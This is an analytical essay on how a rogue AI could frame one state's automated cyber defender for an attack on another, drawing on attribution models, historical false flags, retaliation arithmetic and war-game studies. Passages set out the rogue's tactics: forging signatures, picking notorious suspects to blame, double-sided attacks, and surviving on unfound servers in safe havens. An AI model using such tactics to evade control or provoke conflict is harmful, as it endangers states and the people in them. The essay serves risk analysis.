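The model's main result is that when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. Suppose the evidence left by an attack fits two suspects equally well. If both attack equally often, each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If one starts attacking three times as often as the other, its chance of being guilty rises to 75 per cent and the other's falls to 25 per cent. The less active suspect now runs less risk of retaliation, so it has more reason to attack.

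Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), an article about an earlier version of the paper, quotes Baliga as saying that China or even France could hack the United States and let Russia take the blame if Americans expect attacks to come from Russia. Likewise, if Arvia assumed Belmor was behind every incident, everyone else could attack Arvia without consequences.

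Baliga and his co-authors then let one attacker imitate the others. All else being equal, it prefers to imitate suspects who are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify and easier to copy. A suspect who is easy to identify is useful to imitate because its distinctive marks are strong evidence against it. If Belmor's defender always leaves the same mark, anyone who can copy that mark can produce strong evidence against Belmor.

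One proposal for making defenders more trustworthy is to give each one a recognisable signature, so that other countries can tell it from a rogue AI. Judging by the model, a signature could make things worse if others can copy it. But the forger faces a limit, because Belmor's signature becomes weaker evidence of who attacked the more often the forger imitates Belmor.

The forger in the model only wants to avoid punishment, and it gains nothing if the victim punishes someone else. A rogue AI that hoped to start a fight would want Arvia to be confident enough to strike Belmor. Baliga remarks in the Kellogg Insight article that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to make a hack look Chinese. The paper doesn't model that motive, but a forger who had it would probably choose similar targets, because the suspects who provide the best cover are also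 the ones the victim is most ready to blame.

The rogue may also have less to lose than the attackers in the model, who are all harmed if the victim retaliates. A government has territory, banks and power stations that others can attack, but a rogue AI with copies on servers that nobody has found might lose nothing.

### How much a signature proves

Suppose that before looking at the evidence, Arvia puts the probability that Belmor's defender stopped the cranes at 0.6, that a rogue AI did at 0.1, and that something else did at 0.3. Investigators then find the defender's signature, which appears with probability 0.8 if it stopped the cranes. These numbers are invented to illustrate what Arvia's decision depends on.

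If Arvia ignores the possibility of forgery, it will assume that the signature would appear with probability 0.05 in every other case. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once the evidence is in, the chance that Belmor is guilty is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96.

Now suppose Arvia assumes that a rogue AI would forge the signature, and would do it so well that the signature appears just as often as if Belmor were guilty. The chance becomes

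(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.48 / 0.575 = 0.83.

With a retaliation threshold of 0.8, Arvia still strikes. But if Arvia had started with probabilities of 0.5 for Belmor, 0.2 for a rogue and 0.3 for other causes, the result would be 0.40 / 0.575, or 0.70, and Arvia would not strike.

| | Forgery ignored | Forgery considered | Rogue more likely from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
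| Initial probability: Belmor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Initial probability: rogue AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Initial probability: other causes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of the signature if a rogue did it | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Final probability: Belmor | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Arvia strikes at a threshold of 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |

A signature that the rogue can copy perfectly does not help investigators tell Belmor from the rogue. In the middle column, Belmor is six times as likely as the rogue both before and after investigators find the signature. The signature only makes the other causes unlikely. Even if it appeared 99 per cent of the time instead of 80, the final probability for Belmor would rise only from 0.83 to 0.84.

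The decision therefore depends heavily on how likely Arvia initially thought a rogue was. If the other causes stay at 0.3, Arvia stops striking once it gives the rogue an initial probability above 0.125. A government that had never considered the possibility of a rogue AI would be in the first column, almost certain that Belmor was guilty.

Evidence that is harder for the rogue to copy would be much more useful. Suppose Arvia looks for a second, independent clue that appears with probability 0.8 if Belmor is guilty, 0.4 if a rogue is, and 0.05 otherwise. In the last column, finding the clue would raise the probability of Belmor's guilt from 0.70 to 0.83, and failing to find it would lower it to 0.42. The clue might come from outside the port's network. A spy's report of what Belmor's officers said that night, for example, would probably be harder to fake than traces on a server.

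### A rogue AI as an excuse

If Belmor is innocent, it is much better off when Arvia takes the possibility of a rogue AI seriously. But a guilty Belmor benefits too, because the evidence at the port is the same and Arvia's confidence still falls from 0.83 to 0.70. Belmor would only have to persuade Arvia that a rogue was a little more likely than Arvia had thought, without proving that one stopped the cranes.

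Public warnings about rogue AI could make wrongful retaliation rarer but, according to the 2020 model, they could also encourage governments to launch real attacks. If governments know that an aggressive rogue AI is at large, each becomes a less likely suspect after any given attack and so has more reason to attack.

Similarly, China's reputation for hacking gives other hackers a reason to use Chinese computers, as Baliga and colleagues point out, drawing on work by Singer and Friedman. This in turn makes it easier for Chinese hackers to deny responsibility. In 2009, for example, a research group called the Information Warfare Monitor uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation run from China that had broken into government and commercial networks around the world. The researchers thought the Chinese government might be responsible, but they also considered whether another state was operating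 from China to mislead observers.

The United States had faced the same uncertainty a few years earlier over a hacking campaign called Titan Rain. According to Kellogg Insight, hackers stole specifications for Army helicopters, the Air Force's flight-planning software and schematics for a NASA Mars orbiter. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but they couldn't rule out Chinese civilians or another country. The United States did not retaliate. Baliga and colleagues think it was cautious towards China largely because it feared a false flag. But Titan Rain and GhostNet were both espionage, and governments often tolerate spying even when they know who did it, so the type of attack may have been a bigger reason for the caution.

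A rogue AI might be an even better excuse than a foreign hacker, because nobody could arrest and question it. Belmor could also say that its own defender had gone rogue. That would explain all the technical evidence and still let Belmor deny that anyone had ordered the attack. Arvia would then ask why Belmor had built something it couldn't control.

### How the truth came out in past cyberattacks

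In February 1998, American officials were in a position much like Arvia's, although nobody had framed anyone. Iraq had blocked United Nations weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf when intruders began breaking into unclassified Pentagon computers. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise.

The evidence seemed to fit an Iraqi attack. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified American records, the intruders came through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. They got into logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy its forces. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo sent to every field office on 18 February, described major concerns about the scale and timing of the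 intrusions.

The culprits were two teenagers in California and an older Israeli teenager who had been guiding them. Freeh (1998), then the FBI's director, wrote in *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* that the Air Force's computer emergency team alerted the bureau on 3 February. Agents searched the two Californians' homes 22 days later, on 25 February, and both boys confessed in front of their parents.

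Accounts differ on how firmly officials blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues write that a Defense Department investigation at first attributed the attacks to Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. Records in the National Security Archive collection suggest that officials were seriously worried about Iraq but less sure of its guilt. The Independent's *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer*, published while the culprits were still unknown, listed mischievous teenagers first among possible suspects, along with Saddam Hussein, Hamas, North Korea and a Colombian drug cartel. Officials probably suspected Iraq strongly but never quite concluded that it was guilty.

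The investigation depended on evidence and cooperation that a rogue AI could deny to Arvia. Agents had a court order to intercept the hackers' data, Harvard handed over its system records, and a private citizen whose computer the hackers had used volunteered its logs. Legal restrictions still delayed parts of the work. The FBI could reach the two Californians, who were willing to talk, and agents could fly to Israel, a friendly country, when they needed help with the third suspect. If a rogue AI ran on rented servers in an uncooperative country, investigators would have no home to search and no suspect to interview in person.

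Two later cases involved deliberate deception. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, hackers attacked using North Korean internet addresses. Ellen Nakashima of The Washington Post reported the same year that American authorities had concluded the hackers worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. North Korea was an obvious country to frame because it already had a reputation for hacking Sony Pictures and other targets.

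In 2019, the US National Security Agency reported that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East and hide where the attacks came from. Baliga and colleagues see both cases as examples of their theory, because North Korea and Iran were the kind of notorious suspects a forger should choose.

The two cases show that governments use false flags in cyberspace and sometimes choose a third country to take the blame. We can't infer from them how often false flags work, because a completely successful one would still be on record as a North Korean or Iranian attack. In both cases the Russians also seem to have wanted to hide, which is easier than provoking a war because investigators only had to doubt that Russia was guilty. A rogue AI trying to start a fight would need Arvia to feel nearly certain that Belmor was guilty.

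### Staged attacks that came before wars

In *How to Start a War*, Maddox (2016) studied eight cases of what he calls strategic provocation, in which leaders use deception to bring about violence against their own state and then claim self-defence. Three are American, from Florida, Mexico and the Barbary Coast in the 1800s. The others are Poland and Finland in 1939, Kosovo from 1987, Rwanda in 1994 and Georgia in 2008.

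In all eight cases, the provocateur was one of the two sides. The two from 1939 are the clearest false flags. In some of the others, leaders lured the enemy into a real attack instead of faking one. President Polk, for example, sent troops into territory that Mexico claimed and waited for Mexican forces to respond. The Rwandan case is uncertain because nobody has established who shot down President Habyarimana's plane.

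On 31 August 1939, a German team took over a radio station in the border town of Gleiwitz and broadcast a message as if Polish forces had captured the station. In Maddox's account, the men wore Polish uniforms, and a separate team was to leave a dead body as evidence. The men at the station failed to connect the broadcast to the national network, so only local people heard it. Hitler still complained of Polish provocations the next day and went ahead with the invasion he had already prepared.

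The Soviet Union used a similar pretext against Finland. On 26 November 1939 it accused the Finns of shelling the border village of Mainila and killing four Soviet soldiers. The British War Cabinet doubted this almost at once, noting that the shelling had supposedly happened at 3.45 p.m. and that the Soviets had a formal protest ready by 8.30 p.m. The Soviet Union invaded four days after the incident. By Maddox's account, no Russian leader publicly admitted Soviet responsibility until 2013.

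Neither deception had to be very convincing, because the government behind it had already decided to fight. A rogue AI would have a harder task, since it would need to persuade a government that would otherwise have stayed at peace. This would be easier if some officials in Arvia were already looking for a reason to confront Belmor, as in Malis's model of leaders who want to win over reluctant supporters.

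Maddox's cases can't show how likely a staged attack is to cause a war. All eight ended in serious violence or a seizure of territory, and he gives no rule for choosing them. A fair test would also include failed attempts, some of which he mentions in passing. Polk tried twice to provoke Mexico before he succeeded. In 1962, President Kennedy rejected Operation Northwoods, a military plan to stage Cuban attacks on the United States as an excuse for invading Cuba.

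The case most like staged overreach is the one that opens Maddox's article, though it isn't one of the eight. In July 1697, a group of men led by a Native American known as Esquire Tom attacked an Englishwoman and her three children in Virginia. English colonists were trading peacefully with the Piscataway people at the time but didn't trust them. The colonists assumed the attackers were Piscataway, and a sheriff arrested eight Piscataway men within days.

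The prisoners said that the Iroquois, old enemies of the Piscataway, had offered Esquire Tom a reward to kill a colonist and blame the Piscataway. The Iroquois hoped that the colonists and the Piscataway would fight and weaken each other, allowing the Iroquois to drive out the English and recover territory. A rogue AI would be trying to do almost exactly the same thing to Arvia and Belmor.

The plan failed because the governor of Maryland, Francis Nicholson, didn't punish the Piscataway as a whole. He ordered more patrols, continued the investigation, consulted officials in Virginia and dealt with the individuals involved. The patrols made sense whoever was behind the attack, so he could act before settling that question.

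It is still a single incident, and the evidence for the plot isn't strong. Under threat of immediate hanging, the prisoners had first confessed to helping Esquire Tom, so they had a strong reason to blame somebody more powerful. If the story is true, the Iroquois failed partly because they needed human accomplices who could later talk, and a rogue AI might not need any.

### Would better attribution solve the problem?

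Investigators have far better tools than they had in 1998, and AI should improve them further. Software can search millions of log entries in the time a human analyst takes to read a few hundred. Companies already use AI for this work, as Hugging Face did after the intrusion in July 2026. If investigators could reliably find the real culprit within an hour, staged overreach would become much less dangerous.

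Baliga and colleagues show that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in their model. So does catching more attacks, as long as the victim correctly identifies who launched the additional ones.

Catching more attacks without knowing who carried them out can have the opposite effect. In one of their examples, Iran is the victim and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks but identifies the rest correctly. It then learns to detect all of them, but a third now look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who carried out an attack that looks Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those attacks. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking more often, and because some of its attacks look Israeli, Iran becomes less sure about attacks that look Israeli too. By the end, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can. An AI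 system that found many more intrusions but was poor at identifying the intruder could leave Arvia in the same position.

Getting better at identifying attackers can also backfire. In another of the paper's examples, American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, so any attack containing it is certainly North Korean. But when an apparent attack doesn't contain the code, the analysts become less sure that North Korea has attacked, and less willing to retaliate on the weaker evidence they used to accept. As a result, the chance of a North Korean attack rises from a quarter to a third.

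These results are about deterring attackers who understand what the victim can detect. Once an attack has happened, more information can only make retaliation more accurate. Better attribution should therefore help protect an innocent Belmor, even if it sometimes encourages other attackers.

AI could also help the forger, since a system that can recognise a hacking group's habits may also be able to imitate them. Investigators have an advantage because a forger has to get every detail right, including details it may not know they can check. But a forger can learn from each public explanation of how investigators solved a case. It is hard to say which side will gain more, and the answer could change as new models appear.

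Distrust would remain a problem even if the technology worked well. Suppose Belmor's AI investigator examined the port and concluded that a rogue had forged the evidence. Arvia would suspect that Belmor had designed its investigator to reach that conclusion. If Arvia's investigator found Belmor guilty, Belmor would be just as suspicious. Both sides would more readily believe a third party they trusted, but rivals don't always have one, and the port's owners would have to let it in.

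A forgery also only has to be believed until the fighting starts. Maddox observes that the deceptions he studied were typically exposed within days after it began, too late to prevent it. American leaders waited the three weeks it took to solve Solar Sunrise. But even an investigator who could solve the port case in an hour would be too late if Arvia's defender had orders to strike back within seconds.

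## Retaliation between automated defenders

A single counterattack by Arvia's defender may not help the rogue AI much. To keep both defenders busy, the rogue AI needs Belmor to retaliate and the two sides to keep exchanging attacks. Whether that happens depends on how large each response is and on whether people or software choose it.

### From the first alarm to the rival's reply

After the cranes stop, events pass through four stages before the two states are fighting.

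| Stage | Question | What software could do | What people would normally do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Has someone attacked the port? | Raise the alarm in seconds | Confirm it afterwards |
| Blame | Who did it? | Match the traces to known attackers | Weigh other intelligence and the politics |
| Response | What should Arvia do? | Block traffic, isolate machines, or disable servers abroad | Approve anything outside Arvia's own networks |
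| Rival's reading | Has Arvia attacked Belmor? | Raise Belmor's alarm | Judge what Arvia meant by it |

The response stage matters most. If Arvia's defender wrongly disconnects one of the port's computers, an engineer can reconnect it, but if the defender disables a server in Belmor, Arvia has attacked another state. Belmor then goes through the same four stages, with Arvia as the suspect.

A government might require human approval before retaliating in ordinary times but relax the rule in a crisis. Breaking Defense, a news site, reported on a US Army exercise set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyber war against American military networks. The simulated enemy used AI for attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could manage. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the amount of human involvement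 should vary with the situation, since a country under heavy attack might accept more risk. He was talking about defence in general, but a government could use the same reasoning to drop human approval for retaliation just when a forged attack would be most believable.

In 2014, Edward Snowden, who had leaked files from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* that the agency was developing a system called MonsterMind, which would recognise and block foreign cyberattacks and could fire back without human involvement. He warned that attackers often work through other people's computers, so someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital by mistake. The agency did not confirm his account.

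In a case like Snowden's, the attacker might have taken over the hospital's computer and be sending hostile traffic from it, so a defender could trace the traffic correctly and still hit a victim. If the rogue AI attacked Arvia's port through a hospital in Belmor and Arvia struck back, Arvia would think it had shut down a hostile server, while Belmor would see an attack on a hospital.

### How an exchange grows or dies out

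Suppose each side retaliates with k times the harm it thinks it has suffered, and overestimates that harm by a fraction e. Each retaliation then does k(1 + e) times as much harm as the one before, so the exchange dies out if this multiplier is below 1 and escalates if it is above 1.

Let k be 0.8, so that each side intends to do slightly less damage than it suffered. If neither side overestimates, a first blow of size 1 leads to answers of 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. The first blow and all the answers add up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the first blow. If e is 0.5, each blow is 1.2 times the last, and the tenth answer is about six times the first blow, even though both sides believe they are holding back.

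| Overestimate (e) | Multiplier | Size of tenth answer | Total of all blows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 6.19 | No limit |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the real values for two governments, let alone for defenders that don't exist yet, and real damage is hard to measure on one scale. Each side would also eventually run out of targets or weapons, so no exchange could grow forever.

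The total of five units of damage includes the rogue's attack on the port, so Arvia and Belmor do the other four to each other. With an overestimate of 0.2, they do 24. The rogue therefore gets six times as much damage for the same effort, although the exchange still dies out.

Arvia could plausibly overestimate the attack, because it would count every delayed ship and every machine that the attack reached by accident. When Belmor later strikes a server in Arvia, Belmor will know that the server was its only target, but Arvia will again count everything that broke.

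Restraint by one side can be enough to end the exchange. If Arvia answers each blow with one 1.2 times as large, and Belmor's multiplier is 0.7, each pair of blows is 0.84 times the size of the pair before. The blows shrink as long as Belmor keeps its multiplier below about 0.83. Doubt about who is responsible also helps, because a side that is unsure may not retaliate. If each side answers a blow only 80 per cent of the time, the expected size of each blow is 0.96 times the last, even if both multipliers are 1.2. On average, there are four answers before one side fails to respond.

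Speed affects whether people have time to change k or e, though it isn't in the formula. Ten answers take five minutes at 30 seconds each, but more than two months at a week each, which gives officials time to investigate or telephone each other.

Governments could also deliberately choose a multiplier above 1. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. In one, states program their drone fleets with "red lines" and attack automatically when a rival crosses one. Leaders tighten the rules to look tough in negotiations. A small violation triggers an excessive response, which crosses one of the other side's more serious lines. By the time leaders want to stop, doing so is difficult in practice and makes them look weak. The paper presents this as a future to avoid and doesn't estimate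 how likely it is.

### Catalytic war

The extreme outcome of step 4 is a catalytic war. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, though none ever did. Strategists took the name from chemistry because the third party, like a catalyst, would come through unharmed.

James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear weapons, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that it is becoming more plausible for a third party to start a war between nuclear powers. The third party no longer needs nuclear weapons of its own if it can manipulate the information those powers rely on.

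In 2016, a website called AWD News falsely claimed that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was also a nuclear state. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

The incident shows that a senior official can respond to a crude fake before checking it. But his response was only a tweet, and Israel could easily deny a threat that none of its officials had made. Belmor would find it harder to deny responsibility at the port, because the cranes really have stopped and the traces point to its defender.

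Johnson also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which a third party attacks both states and makes each think the other is responsible. One state strikes first because it believes a larger attack is coming, and the other sees this as unprovoked aggression. Johnson expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst and investigate less carefully.

For example, a rogue AI might stop Arvia's cranes and cut the power in Belmor's capital on the same night, framing each government for the attack on the other. Each government would know that it was innocent and might treat the other's accusations as an excuse for aggression. But the rogue AI would have to forge convincing evidence for both attacks, and if the governments compared that evidence, the coincidence might lead them to suspect a third party. Johnson allows that states might also avoid conflict in another of his scenarios, where AI tools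 might expose false information about missile movements or the accused state might reassure its rival privately.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let software decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. An American law calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Political leaders are also unlikely to give up the most important decision of their lives.

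That is convincing about nuclear weapons, but most of the reasons don't apply to defenders. Militaries choose most nuclear targets in advance, so they gain little from automating the choice. A defender has to find targets that move and change quickly, which is work armed forces do want AI for. Voters who would be horrified by automated nuclear launch might not care whether a person approved the disabling of a server. The objection that an enemy could manipulate the data an AI system relies on applies to both, but a government in a hurry might accept that risk.

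Leaders might therefore keep control of a war but leave the opening exchange to software. They might learn of the conflict only after their automated defenders had done a lot of damage. Leaders would also have little experience to guide them. AI Frontiers expects military AIs to meet for the first time in a live crisis, because states hide their best systems, and considers miscalculation almost certain in that situation.

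### Would an accident look like sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states make the threat of sabotage explicit. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, any state that tried to dominate the others by building far superior AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The threat is also meant to discourage reckless projects that might produce a rogue AI.

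Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions. It starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage such as tampering with training data, open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They think rivals already face this situation, because large data centres are hard to protect.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could make innocent failures look suspicious. Training a large AI model is unpredictable even when the software is working properly, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this unpredictability helps hide many cyberattacks. It also makes it hard for an innocent rival to prove that it did nothing.

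Suppose that 20 per cent of Arvia's training runs fail for unknown reasons even without sabotage, and that sabotage always makes a run fail. These numbers are invented. If Arvia initially sees a 5 per cent chance that Belmor has sabotaged the run, a failure raises that chance to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.21.

Now suppose Belmor has announced that it will sabotage dangerous projects, so Arvia starts at 30 per cent. After the same failure, the chance is

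0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68.

This is still below the retaliation threshold of 0.8 used in the port example. But if the next run also fails, and accidental failures are independent of one another, the chance of sabotage rises to 0.91. The failures would not be independent if one hidden fault caused both, so Arvia's engineers should look for such a fault before anybody retaliates. A failure is also weaker evidence of sabotage when accidents are common. If half of all runs failed even without sabotage, the first failure would raise the chance of sabotage only to 0.46.

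MAIM would probably make an unexplained failure look more like sabotage, though not always enough to justify a response. Iran mistook Stuxnet's damage for faulty equipment. A state whose rivals had openly threatened sabotage would be less likely to make that mistake, but more likely to blame a rival for a real accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify the escalation ladder in advance so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage and escalates needlessly. That would help Arvia judge how serious an attack was, but it would not identify the attacker or prove that an attack had occurred. Their inspection proposals might help more, particularly if AI inspectors could check a project without revealing its secrets.

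A rogue AI might have its own reasons to ruin a training run, for instance if the new model would be a better defender. Under MAIM, it would hardly need to forge evidence against Belmor, because Belmor would already have announced a motive. This is conjecture, as is much about how MAIM would work in practice. In August, the American think tank CNAS (2026) was still calling for an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against China's AI development.

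Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect states to consider sabotage, and even military strikes, if a rival seems close to building AI that would let it dominate them. They conclude that states shouldn't race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at all mental work. They worry that AI will shorten the time for military decisions, making it harder to fit in a call between leaders. That would be a particular problem under MAIM, since the quickest way to clear up an accident might be to ask the rival about it.

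### When a company hits back

A company could start the same kind of exchange without its government's permission. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company finds foreign spy drones near its buildings, apparently trying to steal trade secrets. It destroys the drones and then, without authorisation, attacks drone facilities in the foreign country.

The company's government is outraged and sends in law enforcement. Fearing for their lives and freedom, the executives secretly launch a cyberattack on their own government, hoping to distract it and make it more willing to attack the foreign state. The government correctly traces the attack to the company and responds with military force. Other robotics companies see this as a terrifying precedent, and fighting breaks out between companies and governments around the world. One company eventually releases a biological weapon,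 which kills most people.

The later stages require companies with private armies of robots, so they are a long way from anything that exists. The beginning is easier to believe, where the employees have the means to act alone and think the authorities are too slow to protect them. In the retaliation model, the company would choose k, but the whole country would suffer the reply.

A rogue AI could exploit this by forging an attack from a private company's defender instead of the government's. Belmor might have no access to the company's records and not know whether the company was guilty. Belmor's first statement would then probably be cautious, and Arvia could mistake that caution for evasion.

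### What language models do in simulated crises

Experiments with language models offer some evidence of how AI systems might respond to a rival. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

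On every turn, each side announced an intended action and privately chose its real one. Both sides moved at the same time, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. It told that model the change was an accident but showed the opponent only the action.

This is close to Arvia's position after a staged attack. But the apparent aggressor in Payne's game knew what had happened and could try to explain it, while Belmor would know only that it hadn't ordered an attack.

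Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never accommodated the opponent or withdrew. Adding a deadline raised GPT-5.2's win rate from zero to 75 per cent and lowered Claude's from 100 to 33 per cent. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A government that tested its defender only in calm conditions might therefore badly underestimate k.

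Earlier studies that Payne discusses had broadly similar results. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but their choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

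There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to defenders. According to AI Frontiers, the models in Payne's study chose nuclear options 95 per cent of the time, but Payne calls strategic nuclear attack rare, so that figure presumably includes more limited nuclear steps. Every game also ended with a winner, whereas two governments can let a dispute over a port fade away. A defender would also have a narrower job than leading a superpower, and only the powers its owner gave it.

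Human players can be hasty too. RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises on crises involving AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one called Two Moonshots. Players who believed that moving first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the normal process. According to Girven, RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year. Two hours is long enough to see how officials first react, but not to see whether they would change their minds after a few days.

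### Why most cyberattacks have not escalated

People responding to cyberattacks have generally been more restrained than the models. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding and Dickson, describes three war games for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, in which senior experts played members of the US cabinet. Each game began with a massive cyberattack by Russia, China or Iran. The games differed in how destructive the attack was and how confident the players could be about who was responsible.

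In the Russian game, an attack hit the American electricity grid just as Russia renewed its offensive against Ukraine. Few people died, and the evidence about who attacked was very weak. Across the games, doubt about the attacker's identity kept players from retaliating quickly. That is encouraging if the rogue only hides its identity, but less so if it frames Belmor with a forgery good enough to remove the doubt.

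Jacquelyn Schneider found similar restraint in war games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, where players rarely retaliated for cyberattacks. In survey experiments she later ran with Sarah Kreps, Americans were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack of comparable size.

Uncertainty might make leaders hesitate rather than retaliate. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days. CSIS thought such attacks would give China time while American leaders worked out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or beginning an attack. The game measured how well each side protected or attacked ten targets, not whether leaders would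 retaliate. But if Arvia reacted to the stopped cranes with confusion instead of anger, the rogue would gain time without starting a fight.

The historical record is also fairly reassuring. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in past conflicts, cyber activity nobody could promptly attribute was mostly a nuisance, although some caused significant damage or threatened escalation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as escalating within cyberspace but not yet beyond it. An essay from the Cato Institute, which argues for a restrained American policy, goes further, saying that states have used covert cyber operations to manage escalation.

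Governments have also let deadly accidents pass. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised, saying it had mistaken the ship for an enemy vessel. The United States accepted the explanation and did not retaliate. It had reason to be forgiving because it was more worried about Iran, with which Iraq was at war. Iraq could also admit what it had done, which Belmor could not do if it were innocent. Even a deadly attack with a known culprit therefore need not start an exchange of attacks, but Arvia might be less forgiving towards a rival it already feared.

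Most of this restraint comes from periods when leaders had time to think and attacks did limited damage. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations have acted as a pressure valve in relatively peaceful times since 1991, because they give leaders less threatening options than conventional weapons. In an acute crisis, however, they create more chances for mistakes and provocation, and feedback between attacks can leave policymakers with fewer and fewer options. If that is right, an attack staged by a rogue AI would probably not cause escalation in a quiet period but could be much more dangerous in a crisis.

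AI could also make the attacks more damaging. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, largely because they depended on scarce human experts. He expects AI to ease that shortage. Governments that ignored small attacks might not ignore larger ones.

Better defenders could also weaken restraint. CSIS's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* attributes American reluctance to retaliate partly to weak defences at home. The United States has powerful cyber weapons but a huge number of vulnerable systems that an enemy could attack in return. If a new defender protected those systems, American leaders would have less to fear from a counterattack and might be more willing to strike.

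## Shelter in the gaps that distrust leaves

A rogue AI can benefit from the distrust between Arvia and Belmor even if neither attacks the other, as long as they fail to work together to remove it. A safe haven is a network or territory where a rogue system survives because those who could remove it will not cooperate. In the port example, the safe haven is the rented servers in a third country. Belmor knows their address but can't act on it without Arvia's logs.

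This route requires much less of the rogue than retaliation does, and the evidence for it is better because human criminals have profited from this kind of distrust for decades.

### Five gaps

Distrust could protect a rogue in at least five ways.

| Gap | In the port example | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | Belmor won't say how it found the rogue | A Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency kept secret |
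| Refused entry | Arvia won't let Belmor's defender search its networks | The American ban on Kaspersky antivirus software |
| Fear of provocation | Arvia leaves the rogue alone because it thinks Belmor owns it | No clear case |
| Nobody acts | Each waits for the other, or for the third country | Ransomware gangs based in Russia |
| Deliberate shelter | Belmor protects the rogue because it is useful | The 2014 Yahoo hack |

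Belmor may have found the rogue through a secret flaw in the software on the rented servers. If it tells Arvia this, Arvia will fix the same flaw in its own systems, and Belmor will lose a way of spying on them. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes a similar point about arms control, which is hard to verify in cyberspace because a flaw loses its value once disclosed. The National Security Agency kept one Windows flaw secret for years so that it could exploit it. The agency's tool for doing so leaked in 2017, and the WannaCry worm then used it to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

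Belmor could share the address without saying how it got it. But Arvia would then be shutting down servers on the word of a suspected attacker, which might have chosen the address to make Arvia break something important.

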